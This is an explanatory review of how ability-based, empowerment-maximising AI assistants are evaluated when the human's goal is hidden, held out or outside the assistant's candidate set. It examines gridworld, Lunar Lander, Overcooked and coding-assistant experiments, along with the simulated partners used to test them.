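# Evaluating assistance when the assistant does not know what the human wants

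## What ability-based assistance is, and what it means to grade it

Ability-based assistance means building AI systems that help people by increasing what they can bring about, without estimating what they want. The assistant may be a robot that shares a room with someone, a copilot that shares the controls of a vehicle, or a language model. Most work on AI assistance instead uses goal inference, in which the assistant observes a person, estimates their goal and acts on the estimate. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed skipping the estimate and ran what they believed was the first successful test of the idea with real users.

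Such an assistant is hard to grade. It is designed to work without knowing the person's goal, but whether it helps ordinarily depends on that goal. Opening a door helps someone who wants to go through it, does nothing for someone who wants to stay put, and annoys someone who has just shut it to keep out a draught.

Du and colleagues draw a scene in which a robot operates four doors for a person who wants to reach the place behind door C. In one version, the robot tries to infer the person's goal, wrongly concludes that it is behind door B, and opens that door. In the other, the robot works out which doors would add to the places the person can reach. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens only B and C. The person walks through C, and the robot never had to find out that C was the goal.

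The second robot did better, but a reader can tell only because the drawing marks C as the goal. Without that mark, the drawing would show a person with two open doors where there might have been one, and whether that is an improvement depends on the person.

### Assistance games and goal inference

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process with two actors. At each step, the human and the assistant each choose an action, and these actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function scores what happens by how much the human wants it, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

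*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this setting as what researchers now call an assistance game. Chance first picks a starting state and a set of reward parameters, θ, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does well only if the human does, which gives it a reason to learn θ as the game proceeds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts with an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not.

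The human also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person can make two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 should, if working alone, make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1.00). But a robot that sees two paperclips may well conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.04 but can gain 3.2 from the robot.

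An assistant in such a game usually keeps a probability for each goal on a list of candidates. After every human action, it raises the probability of the goals that would have made that action likely. This commonly goes wrong in two ways. First, the true goal may be missing from the list. Because the probabilities still have to add up to one, the assistant can become quite confident in a goal that the person does not have. Second, the assistant's model of the person may be wrong. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. If someone misjudges the physics of a machine, or hesitates, an assistant that assumes this will treat their behavior as evidence for goals they never had.

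These failures occur when particular assumptions are wrong, and goal inference is hard to beat when the assumptions hold. Du and colleagues themselves found it the better choice when the list of goals was short and correct. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object more broadly that assistance games presuppose a true utility function that the robot can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour may not be enough to identify them. On that view, a longer list of candidate goals or a better model of the person would not be enough.

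### Empowerment and its stand-ins

To increase a person's ability, an assistant needs a measure of ability. Most of this research uses empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

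Formally, let A be a sequence of actions over some fixed number of steps, and S′ the state of the world at the end. The empowerment of a starting state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the final state before the actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information that the actions give about the final state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. Nobody has to follow the maximising distribution, which is used only to give the state a score.

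When nothing in the world is random, the actions determine the final state, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which one can arrange by giving equal probability to one action sequence per state. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Two reachable states give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

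Empowerment in the door scene can be calculated the same way, if the person's current spot counts as one of the places. With every door shut, the person can reach one place, so empowerment is 0 bits. With only B open, they can reach two, which gives 1 bit. With B and C open, they can reach three, which gives about 1.58 bits. If A and D are opened as well, empowerment stays at about 1.58 bits, because neither adds a place the person couldn't already reach.

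Randomness lowers empowerment. Suppose two buttons lead to two different rooms, but each button sends the person to the other button's room one time in ten. Both rooms are still reachable, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 because the choice of button no longer fully determines the room. Empowerment was originally a quantity an agent computed for itself, whereas an assistant computes it for the human. Du and colleagues multiply the human's empowerment by a chosen weight and add it to whatever other reward the assistant has, such as a penalty for collisions.

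The empowerment formula doesn't include goals, so a broom cupboard and the room with the person's bed in it each count as one reachable state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. In its construction, a robot can either make a board of switches respond to the human while blocking every goal the human might have, or freeze the switches and let the human reach any of those goals. With seven switches, four goals and three moves, responsive switches give 9 bits of empowerment, counting whole histories rather than only final states, while frozen switches give about 3.7. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore makes the switches respond and blocks the goals. The example is artificial, but it shows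 that more empowerment doesn't guarantee more attainable goals.

Results in the other direction depend on assumptions about which goals people have. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that in a world with finitely many states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later, provided the possible rewards favour no state over another. They also show that when the likely rewards do favour some states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. The second case seems more realistic, since people care a great deal about some differences between outcomes and not at all about most.

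Ji and colleagues also separate two quantities that often share a name. Potential empowerment, which is the empowerment defined above, is the control a person has available, and effective empowerment is the control they exercise. A hiker at a mountain peak can take any trail, so she has high potential empowerment even if she stays there. If she takes different trails on different days, she also has high effective empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) built an assistant around effective empowerment. They measure how much information the human's current action carries about the state at a random later moment, given how the human and the assistant actually behave, and add this up over time with a discount.

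A person choosing once among eight open doors, each leading somewhere different, has 3 bits of empowerment. Someone who uses only two of the doors, equally often, has 1 bit of effective empowerment, and someone who always takes the same door has none. Effective empowerment is appealing partly because an assistant can collect data only on what the person does, not on the best possible behaviour. Myers and colleagues also argue that it directs help towards the states the person wants to reach instead of all states. However, a person who uses two doors has the same effective empowerment whether they have no interest in the other six or find them locked.

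Empowerment can rarely be computed exactly outside small worlds, because there are too many action sequences to check. A person with five possible moves has 3,125 sequences of five moves and almost ten million sequences of ten. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), also by Salge, Glackin and Polani, therefore estimates empowerment from a sample of sequences in a world of discrete states, where different end states can be counted. Du and colleagues needed a method fast enough for a copilot to learn while a person was playing, in a game where positions are continuous and almost no two end states coincide. They used a rollout proxy, which simulates a handful of random action sequences from the current state (ten in their landing game) and takes the variance of the final states. The proxy is high if random actions lead to widely different places.

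Ranking situations by the variance of their final states can give a different order from ranking them by the number of distinguishable final states. Two end points ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and give 1 bit of empowerment. Eight end points spaced one metre apart have a variance of only 5.25 but give 3 bits, so the proxy ranks the two situations the wrong way round. Noise can also raise the variance, since a craft in a gusty wind may end up in many different places without its pilot having any control. Du and colleagues say that their proxy assumes noise is small and similar everywhere. They checked it against the known empowerment of a pendulum, where it correctly peaked in the upright position. Myers and colleagues consider random rollouts unworkable in complex environments, and instead train a neural network to estimate how much the human's action improves a prediction of the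 future. With either method, the assistant maximises a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy for helping.

### What a reward is for

Papers in this field describe their methods as goal-agnostic, or as working without inferring rewards. What that means depends on which of three uses the reward would otherwise have had. Developers can train the assistant to increase the reward. They can also use the reward to choose among versions of the assistant, by trying several settings and keeping the one that performs best. Finally, an evaluator can use it to score the finished assistant, reporting how well people did with its help.

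An assistance game uses an explicit reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Each goal is a plan of a house. The assistant never sees the plan, but its reward depends on it. Each block that the human or the assistant correctly places or removes earns one point, and each mistake loses one. The assistant was trained on this reward, then scored by progress towards the plans of houses kept out of training. So a goal that an assistant never sees can still shape what it does, through the reward used in training.

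The copilot that Du and colleagues tested with real users was trained, tuned and evaluated on task success. It helped people land a simulated spacecraft between two flags whose positions it could not see. Its training reward depended on landing successfully at that spot, with the empowerment proxy added as a bonus. The researchers tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001, which gave the best performance. They then scored the copilot by the share of successful landings. The phrase "without inferring their goals" is true of this copilot in the narrow sense that it did not explicitly estimate the pilot's goal.

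Myers and colleagues went further and trained their assistant only on an estimate of effective empowerment, with no task reward. To test it, they paired it with simulated humans in a grid of obstacles and a cooking game, and compared it with other methods by the task reward the pair earned. This is fair, because the paper's title is about how the assistant learns, and a reader who wants to know whether the assistant is useful will care more about dishes served than about bits of empowerment. But the comparison still relied on a reward specification that the assistant had no access to, since someone had decided that a finished dish was good and a dish left on the counter was not.

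"Reward-free" is usually a claim about training, and it can be true of training even when a reward is still used to select and score assistants. How much this matters depends on what people do with the scores. If an evaluator only measures how often people reach certain goals and publishes the result, the choice of goals doesn't affect the assistant that users get. But if developers keep only the versions that score well, the evaluator's view of what people want shapes the assistant, though more slowly than a training signal would and with less information. The question is how far evaluating ability-based assistants reintroduces reward specification through selection and scoring, and whether anyone could show, without specifying a reward, that such an assistant helps.

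## Tests in which the assistant is not told the goal

Evaluators of ability-based assistants almost always hide the person's goal from the assistant. This can mean three different things, and an assistant that does well under one may not do well under the others.

A hidden goal is one that the human can see and the assistant can't. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) tests a copilot that shifts a pilot's commands towards those of an expert. Only the pilot receives information about the target. In *Assistron* (2026), a person directs a real robot by voice and joystick, and only the person sees a picture of how some objects should end up. Hiding the goal tests whether an assistant can help without being told what to aim for. The goal may still be very familiar to the assistant, because its developers may have trained it on the same goal thousands of times.

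A held-out goal is one that the developers never use in training or tuning. It tests whether what the assistant learned generalizes beyond the goals it practised on. The house-building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues faced goals that were both hidden and held out. Across 1,000 test episodes, a simulated builder working alone completed 70.8% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the builder completed 79.8% and placed or broke 158 blocks. With another assistant, trained on the same kind of houses using a standard learning algorithm called PPO, the builder completed 71.6% and placed or broke 203 blocks, which is hardly better than working alone.

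A goal can also lie outside the assistant's candidate set, so that the assistant cannot represent it as something the person might want. A new house plan is still a plan, so Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant could consider it. But no plan could have expressed a wish by the builder to lay the roof without help. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier systems for sharing control with a robot often limited goals to locations or to behaviours from previous interactions. The paper's own robot considers goals such as opening an oven, and allows for the goal to change partway through. Testing an assistant with goals outside its set shows what happens when the developers were wrong about what people might want.

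This last problem also affects ability-based assistants. They have no list of goals, but they do have a list of the things they count. An assistant that counts the places a person can reach cannot take into account that she would like the furniture left where it is.

### The blocks gridworld

In 2020, Du and colleagues built a small grid world to compare empowerment with goal inference. A simulated human heads straight for a goal square. Some squares hold blocks that are too heavy for the human to move, but the assistant can push a block onto any adjacent free square. The assistant can see the human and the blocks but not the goal. In one version, the human starts in a corner, shut in by two blocks. In the other, the human starts in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the human hadn't reached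 the goal after 1,000 steps.

Du and colleagues tested the goal-inference assistant with two lists of candidate goals, a long one with every square on the grid and a short one with only two squares. They ran each list with the true goal included and with it missing. The empowerment assistant had no list, and instead counted the different arrangements of human and blocks at the end of 1,000 sampled futures. They also tested their variance proxy, which takes less computation, and an "oracle" that knew the goal.

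The table gives the share of trials in which the human reached the goal, followed by the mean number of steps.

| Assistant | Human starts in corner | Human starts in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short list, goal included | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, short list, goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, long list, goal included | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Goal inference, long list, goal missing | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
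| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

In the centre version, goal inference with a short, correct list of goals always succeeded and took 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. With the long list, it succeeded only half the time, whether or not the list included the true goal. Removing the true goal from the short list cut success from 100% to 55%, so in this world using too long a list did about as much harm as leaving the true goal off the short one.

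In every failure, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The human walked to the next square and waited for the block to move. Because this assistant learned only from the human's moves, it learned nothing while the human waited, and both stayed put until time ran out. A real person would presumably have signaled the problem by waving or shouting. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at this point would have solved the problem, because removing a block from beside the human gives the human more places to go. The assistant that used their proxy for empowerment also blocked the goal occasionally, because the proxy was inaccurate.

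*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a person may have no move that corrects the robot, even when the true goal is among the robot's candidates. This can happen when every good opening move for the true goal is also good for some other goal. Suppose the true goal has one good opening move, and the other goal has two, including that one. A person with the true goal always makes the shared move, and a person with the other goal makes it half the time, so when the robot sees that move, the odds in favour of the true goal only double. A robot that began more than two-thirds sure of the other goal will still favour it. The paper's own example, in which a person and a robot build a structure out of blocks, has the same two-thirds threshold.

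The step counts in the gridworld need some care, because Du and colleagues averaged them after removing the failed trials. According to the table, goal inference in the centre version was faster with the long list (2.27 steps) than with the short correct one (2.57), and more than twice as fast as empowerment. But the long-list average covers only the half of the trials that goal inference finished, and these may well have been the ones with easy goals. Counting each failure as 1,000 steps raises that average to about 501, but this figure doesn't mean much either, since the human would have stayed stuck however long the researchers had waited. Empowerment comes out ahead of goal inference with the long list if each failure counts as more than about 7.3 steps.

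The comparison with the short correct list does not have this problem, because both methods always succeeded. Empowerment did take nearly twice as many steps there, because it did not know the goal in a case where knowing it would have been easy.

The set-up also suits empowerment because the human always starts out trapped, so letting it out helps with almost any goal. Du and colleagues reasonably chose these starting positions because assistance matters most there. But the experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the assistant would do for someone who can already walk to the goal and might be better off if the assistant did nothing.

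Four years later, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues used the same kind of gridworld and made it harder by increasing the number of blocks from two to five, seven and ten. They averaged the human's reward over 20 training runs. With two blocks, their assistant and Du and colleagues' ended up about equal, though Myers and colleagues' took longer to learn. With more blocks, Du and colleagues' assistant did worse than one that acted at random, while the human still earned substantially more with Myers and colleagues' assistant, which maximises effective empowerment. Goal inference and a method that infers a reward function from behaviour also failed on all but the easiest version.

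The perfect scores reported in 2020 therefore depended on a world with very few blocks. Doing worse than random suggests that the assistant was getting in the human's way. The newer method also needed to plan, since it performed much worse when Myers and colleagues had it take the most empowering action at each step without regard for later steps. It differs from the older method in both how it estimates empowerment and how it learns from that estimate, so the experiment doesn't isolate one reason why the older method failed.

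### Maximising another agent's choices

An assistant can also learn to give others more choice by watching them, without simulating their possible futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers for a "leader", an artificial agent with its own goal. They rewarded the helper for how much choice the leader had, and proposed three ways to measure this. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in a given number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after those steps, given how the leader behaves. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, so it is high when several actions are likely. In a world without randomness, entropic choice equals the information that the leader's actions give about its later state, so it is closely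 related to effective empowerment.

The researchers scored each helper by how well the leader did. They also trained a "supervised" helper directly on the leader's reward. Comparing the other helpers with this one shows how much a helper loses by not having the reward.

The first tests used two small grids. In one, the leader must reach an apple through a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In the other, the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor, and the helper can block the entrance. Whether the helper behaved well depended on how many steps ahead it measured the leader's choice and how much weight it gave to later choice. A helper that looked only a short way ahead left the door shut if it gave later steps little weight. If it gave them a good deal of weight, it stood permanently at the corridor's entrance, because a leader who enters a corridor has fewer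 options than one who stays in the open.

The corridor is a serious problem for any method of this kind, since people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having the child.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on the two grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and kept out of the leader's way at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests. The original setting of 10 failed both. Someone who knows where the apple is can easily pick a horizon that works, but it's much less clear how to pick one for a person whose goal is unknown.

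The larger experiments used immediate choice, which takes far less computation. In a foraging game, two agents can eat an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers first trained a pair of agents to do this, then took one of them as the leader and gave it a new helper. After training on the leader's immediate choice, this helper did about as well as the supervised one, and much better than a helper that acted at random or one that tried to visit many different states.

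In a game of tag, three adversaries chased the leader and three helpers could get in their way. The adversaries caught the leader 7.55 times per episode with no helpers, 7.12 times with helpers that moved at random, 6.94 times with supervised helpers trained on the leader's actual reward, and 2.87 times with helpers that maximised the leader's choice. The supervised helpers did little better than the random ones, so they had barely learned anything. Franzmeyer and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because the supervised helpers got a signal mainly when an adversary caught the leader, whereas the helpers that maximised choice got one at every step. Choice was therefore easier to learn from in this game, but that doesn't make it a better goal than the leader's reward.

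In the last experiment, which involved no movement, a helper received one unit of each of three resources at every step and shared them between two consumers, each of whom disliked one of the three. The failure rate was the fraction of attempts in which a consumer reached for a resource and didn't have it. It was 0.336 with random sharing and 0.081 with supervised training. Helpers that maximised choice had failure rates between 0.071 and 0.082, depending on how choice was measured. The standard deviations are about 0.18, so none of the trained helpers was clearly better than another.

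In all of these games, the helper was not told the leader's goal, but that goal was the same in training and in the test. In foraging and tag, the researchers also computed immediate choice from the leader's policy, which they had already trained to collect apples or to escape. A leader that is good at collecting apples is undecided when it could go for several of them, and quite predictable when it has to wait for a partner beside one. So although the helper never received the leader's reward, the immediate choice value it received depended heavily on the leader's goal. This is legitimate, since a real assistant can also watch what people do, but the results may not hold for a leader who wants something new.

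### Tests with new goals and the wrong set of goals

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. Its copilot replaces the pilot's action only if the copilot's own action would be better for every goal the pilot might have. This rule, which the paper calls goal-agnostic, can be applied without knowing the pilot's goal, but it requires a set of possible goals and an estimate of how good each action is for each of them. The researchers could therefore give the copilot the wrong set and see what happened.

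Researchers tested this with a simulated arm that has to touch targets. A simulated pilot that sometimes acted at random hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with a copilot that had the correct set of goals. When the researchers trained the copilot's estimates on only five target positions and then let targets appear anywhere, the pilot hit 2.4 per minute, so the copilot lost about half of its benefit. When the copilot didn't have the real set of goals and instead treated the positions that the arm might reach next as goals, the pilot hit 2.9 per minute, and the copilot lost about a quarter of its benefit.

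Assistance can more easily make an expert pilot worse. With targets in only one quarter of the space, the expert hit 19.05 targets per minute alone, 19.7 with the copilot that had the correct goals, and 17.9 with the one trained on five positions. The drop may be due to chance, but this kind of harm would be expected. McMahan and colleagues prove that their rule doesn't make a near-optimal pilot worse. Their proof relies on the pilot's actual goal being in the set of possible goals, because only then must an action that is better for every goal in the set also be better for the actual one.

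Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest recent test with language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained assistants to suggest code while someone else is writing a program. They reasoned that a programmer writing something predictable has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when a real decision comes up. To build the training data, they took attempted solutions to 4,138 problems from the programming site Codeforces and cut each one off at a random point. A language model that saw the code so far, but not the problem, then estimated how likely the rest was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, which was about 80% in their simulated tests.

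Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection. They used only a recent release so that the models wouldn't have been trained on the problems. Another language model played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code itself, for up to 50 rounds per problem. A program counted as a success only if it passed all the problem's test cases. With one of the assistants, based on a small Llama model, the programmer succeeded more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random amount of code.

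Unlike the goals in most earlier tests of ability-based assistance, these were hidden in training and new in the test. But every simulated programmer wanted to solve a competitive programming problem, as had everyone who wrote the training programs. A programmer with an unusual aim would presumably write less predictable code, and the assistant should then hold back, but the test included no such programmers. Ellis and colleagues caution that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty.

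The test also paired one assistant with one simulated user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes this setup as usual for goal-agnostic work. *Assistron* (2026) and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) use demanding hidden goals and study assistants that infer goals.

### The score is an average over goals

In each of these tests, the evaluator has people (or programs) pursue various goals and reports how well they do on average. Let p(g) be the probability that the person attains goal g with the assistant's help, and let w(g) be the weight of that goal, such as the share of test episodes in which it comes up. The weights add up to one. The assistant's score is then

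Score = Σ w(g) · p(g), summed over every goal g in the goal family.

If outcomes can be better or worse rather than just successes or failures, the expected reward replaces p(g). In their theory, Myers and colleagues use the human's expected reward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They note that the distribution could represent uncertainty about one person, a range of skills that the person might try out, or a population of people who want different things. A distribution that is sensible for one of these interpretations may not be sensible for another.

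The formula leaves the evaluator to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat these decisions separately. The robot in their model knows the family of goals but has no belief about which one the human is pursuing. Instead, whoever watches the interaction and tries to work out the goal assigns a probability to each one.

The weights alone can change which assistant is better. Suppose two assistants face the same four goals, with these success rates:

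| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Assistant 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, Assistant 1 wins 0.7 to 0.6. If goals 1 and 2 get a weight of 0.4 each and the other two get 0.1 each, Assistant 2 wins 0.84 to 0.7. Assistant 2 leads when goals 1 and 2 together have more than 62.5% of the weight. The assistants are the same in both cases, and neither needs to know the weights.

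The effect of equal weights depends on how the evaluator divides up the goals, so they are not a neutral choice. Suppose goal 1 is to get to the kitchen and goal 2 is to get to the study. An evaluator who wants more detail might replace the kitchen with the fridge, the sink, the oven and the table, and divide the study into four places as well. There are now ten goals, still weighted equally at 0.1 each, so the kitchen and the study have a total weight of 0.4 each. If the success rates stay the same, Assistant 2 wins.

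Changing the weight given to each goal can reverse the ranking of two assistants unless one does at least as well as the other on every goal. Evaluators could therefore make their results more useful by publishing success rates for each goal or group of goals, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Du and colleagues' table separates people whose goal is on the short list from people whose goal isn't, so it allows a rough comparison of the two assistants for different mixes of people. In the centre version, goal inference takes 2.57 steps for someone whose goal is on the list. For someone whose goal isn't, it takes 3.3 steps in 55% of trials and fails in the rest. Empowerment takes 4.8 steps for everyone. If a failure counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference has the lower average only when more than 99.5% of people have a goal on the list. If a failure counts as 20 steps, perhaps because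 people give up and ask someone else, about 73% is enough. Which assistant is better depends on what people want and how much they mind failing, and an evaluator who settles these questions has already done a good part of the work of specifying a reward.

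## Simulated people as test partners

How often a person reaches a goal also depends on the person, and most tests so far have used a program in place of a human. Researchers use simulated partners because an assistant may need thousands of practice rounds, and because a program can behave the same way with every assistant they want to compare.

A simulated partner has a goal and a policy for pursuing it. It usually makes some kind of mistake, since a partner that never errs needs help only if something in the environment blocks it. Some partners also have a rule for adapting to the assistant, though most don't. The simulated human in Du and colleagues' gridworld made no mistakes and did not adapt, so it could wait beside a blocked goal until time ran out.

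Each part of a simulated person is an assumption that the evaluator makes about people, and the success probability p(g) depends on all of these assumptions. Publishing a success rate for each goal lets readers change the weights of the goals, but they still can't see the results for a different partner.

### Four impaired pilots

Before trying their copilot on people, Du and colleagues tried it on simulated pilots. The pilots played the same game, Lunar Lander, using a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The researchers first trained a good pilot that could see the flags, and it landed successfully 58.2% of the time. Then, following an earlier study of shared control, they impaired it in four ways.

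They trained two copilots with each impaired pilot, one with the empowerment proxy added to its reward and a plain one without it. They then tested every copilot with every pilot, counted successful landings over 100 games, and averaged over ten random seeds. The table gives each pilot's landing rate with the copilot of each kind that did best with that pilot.

| Pilot | Impairment | Alone | Plain copilot | Empowerment copilot |
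|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | Repeats its last command with probability 0.85 | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | Gives a wrong command with probability 0.3 | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor-only | Steers left or right towards the flags but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The noisy pilot landed more than two and a half times as often with the empowerment copilot as it did alone. With the plain copilot, it did slightly worse than alone. Readers can see this only because Du and colleagues also reported how the pilots did without help.

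The laggy pilot did about equally well with either copilot. Testing only this pilot would have made the empowerment bonus look useless, while testing only the noisy pilot would have made it look essential. The two pilots have the same goal and the same underlying policy, so the difference in results comes entirely from the kind of mistake they make.

A laggy pilot makes a fresh choice about once every seven steps. Its commands are sensible but late, and a copilot that remembers the last 20 commands, as these did, may learn to correct for the delay. The noisy pilot gets five commands in a row right only about 17% of the time. Du and colleagues found that the bonus leads the copilot to keep the craft stable, and scattered errors probably do less harm when the craft is stable. Real players presumably make both kinds of mistake and others, such as misjudging when to brake. The benefit for them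 would depend on the mix, and the simulation provides no evidence about that mix. Du and colleagues later used the laggy pilot, the only one that gained nothing from the bonus, to pretrain the copilots for their study with people.

The no-op pilot hardly simulates a person with a goal, but it is a useful control. It gives no hint of where the flags are, and the copilot can't see them, so the copilot achieves any landing alone. The sensor-only pilot reveals the direction of the flags at every step, yet with the empowerment copilot it landed only 1.1 percentage points more often than the no-op pilot. Each rate comes from about 1,000 games, so the difference could easily be chance. With the plain copilot, the sensor-only pilot did worse than the no-op pilot. Neither copilot seems to have made much use of the sensor-only pilot's steering, although responding to the pilot is a large part of a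 copilot's job.

None of these pilots learned anything about its copilot. A person might notice that the copilot always slowed the descent and stop braking to concentrate on steering, which would raise the landing rate. Someone who felt the copilot was fighting them might push harder against it or give up.

### A partner that imitates recorded play

An evaluator can copy people's behaviour, including their mistakes, instead of inventing mistakes. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues took a partner of this kind from earlier work for their tests in the cooking game Overcooked. The partner is a neural network trained to predict what people did in recorded play, a method called behavioural cloning. It picks up ingredients and cooks them, while the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The evaluator still decides whose play to copy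 but doesn't design the partner's policy or mistakes, and the partner's goal is whatever the recorded players were trying to do.

The table shows the average task reward that the pair earned in three kitchens. The margins reflect variation between training runs.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
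| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

The assistant that maximised effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen, but most of the alternatives were weak. In Cramped Room, an assistant that acted at random scored 30 points more than one that inferred a reward function from the partner's behaviour. The two scored about the same in Coordination Ring (6.02 and 5.96), and reward inference scored only a point more in Asymmetric Advantages. Du and colleagues' method scored lower than the random assistant in all three kitchens.

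The random assistant is therefore the right baseline, and effective empowerment beat it by 21%, 40% and 32% respectively. These are decent gains, but much smaller than the comparison with the older empowerment method suggests. The table also provides little evidence against goal inference in general, since a goal-inference method that can't reliably beat random behaviour is probably not working as intended.

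Including an assistant that stood still would have been useful. A random assistant sometimes moves an onion to a helpful place and sometimes blocks the way, so its score doesn't measure how well the partner would do alone. In a cramped kitchen, the partner might well have scored more than 69 points with the assistant standing still in a corner. The older method's score of 5 suggests its assistant was in the way nearly all the time.

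Myers and colleagues report that in Coordination Ring, their assistant learned to wait for the partner to put an onion in a pot and then add another onion to the same pot. An assistant trying to finish a dish as soon as possible might have gone first to a different pot that was nearly full. By following the partner, the assistant increased the effect of the partner's last action. Whether this is better depends on whether the partner had a reason for starting a new pot, and a clone has no reasons to ask about.

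A clone is most realistic in situations that resemble the recordings. An unusual assistant can create situations that no recorded player ever faced, and the clone may get stuck where a person would walk around the obstacle. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the clone getting stuck rather than from the assistant being unhelpful. The assistant also learned by trial and error alongside this kind of partner, so we can't tell from the results how it would do with a cook who had different habits.

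The human in Myers and colleagues' theory is a different sort of person from their cook. In the theory, the human chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the reward the human can expect after taking that action, and β says how reliably the human picks better actions. If one action is worth 1 and the only other is worth 0, the human picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and over 99% of the time when β is 5. Q depends on what the assistant will do next. So if the assistant changes, this human's choices change too, as if the human knew the assistant perfectly well. The cook in the experiment was trained to do what the recorded players did, whichever assistant it now had. Real people are probably somewhere in between, since they adapt to a new partner but take a while to do it. Myers and colleagues themselves list the lack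 of tests with real humans as a limitation.

### A language model that plays a programmer

In Ellis and colleagues' coding test, the language model Gemma-3-27B plays the programmer. It writes an assessment of each suggestion before accepting or rejecting it, and it can also declare the program finished. Otherwise it adds up to ten tokens of its own, roughly a line of code. With at most 50 rounds, it can write no more than 500 tokens itself, so any longer program has to include accepted suggestions.

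The instructions to the model determine much of how the simulated programmer behaves. They require it to accept any suggestion that helps and doesn't introduce a bug, even a minor or short one. It can't change existing code, and it may attempt each problem only once. A real programmer can delete a bad suggestion a minute after accepting it, or turn down a correct one because it is distracting. The published prompts also contain only the current code and the current suggestion, so the model has little basis for noticing that an assistant has been unreliable.

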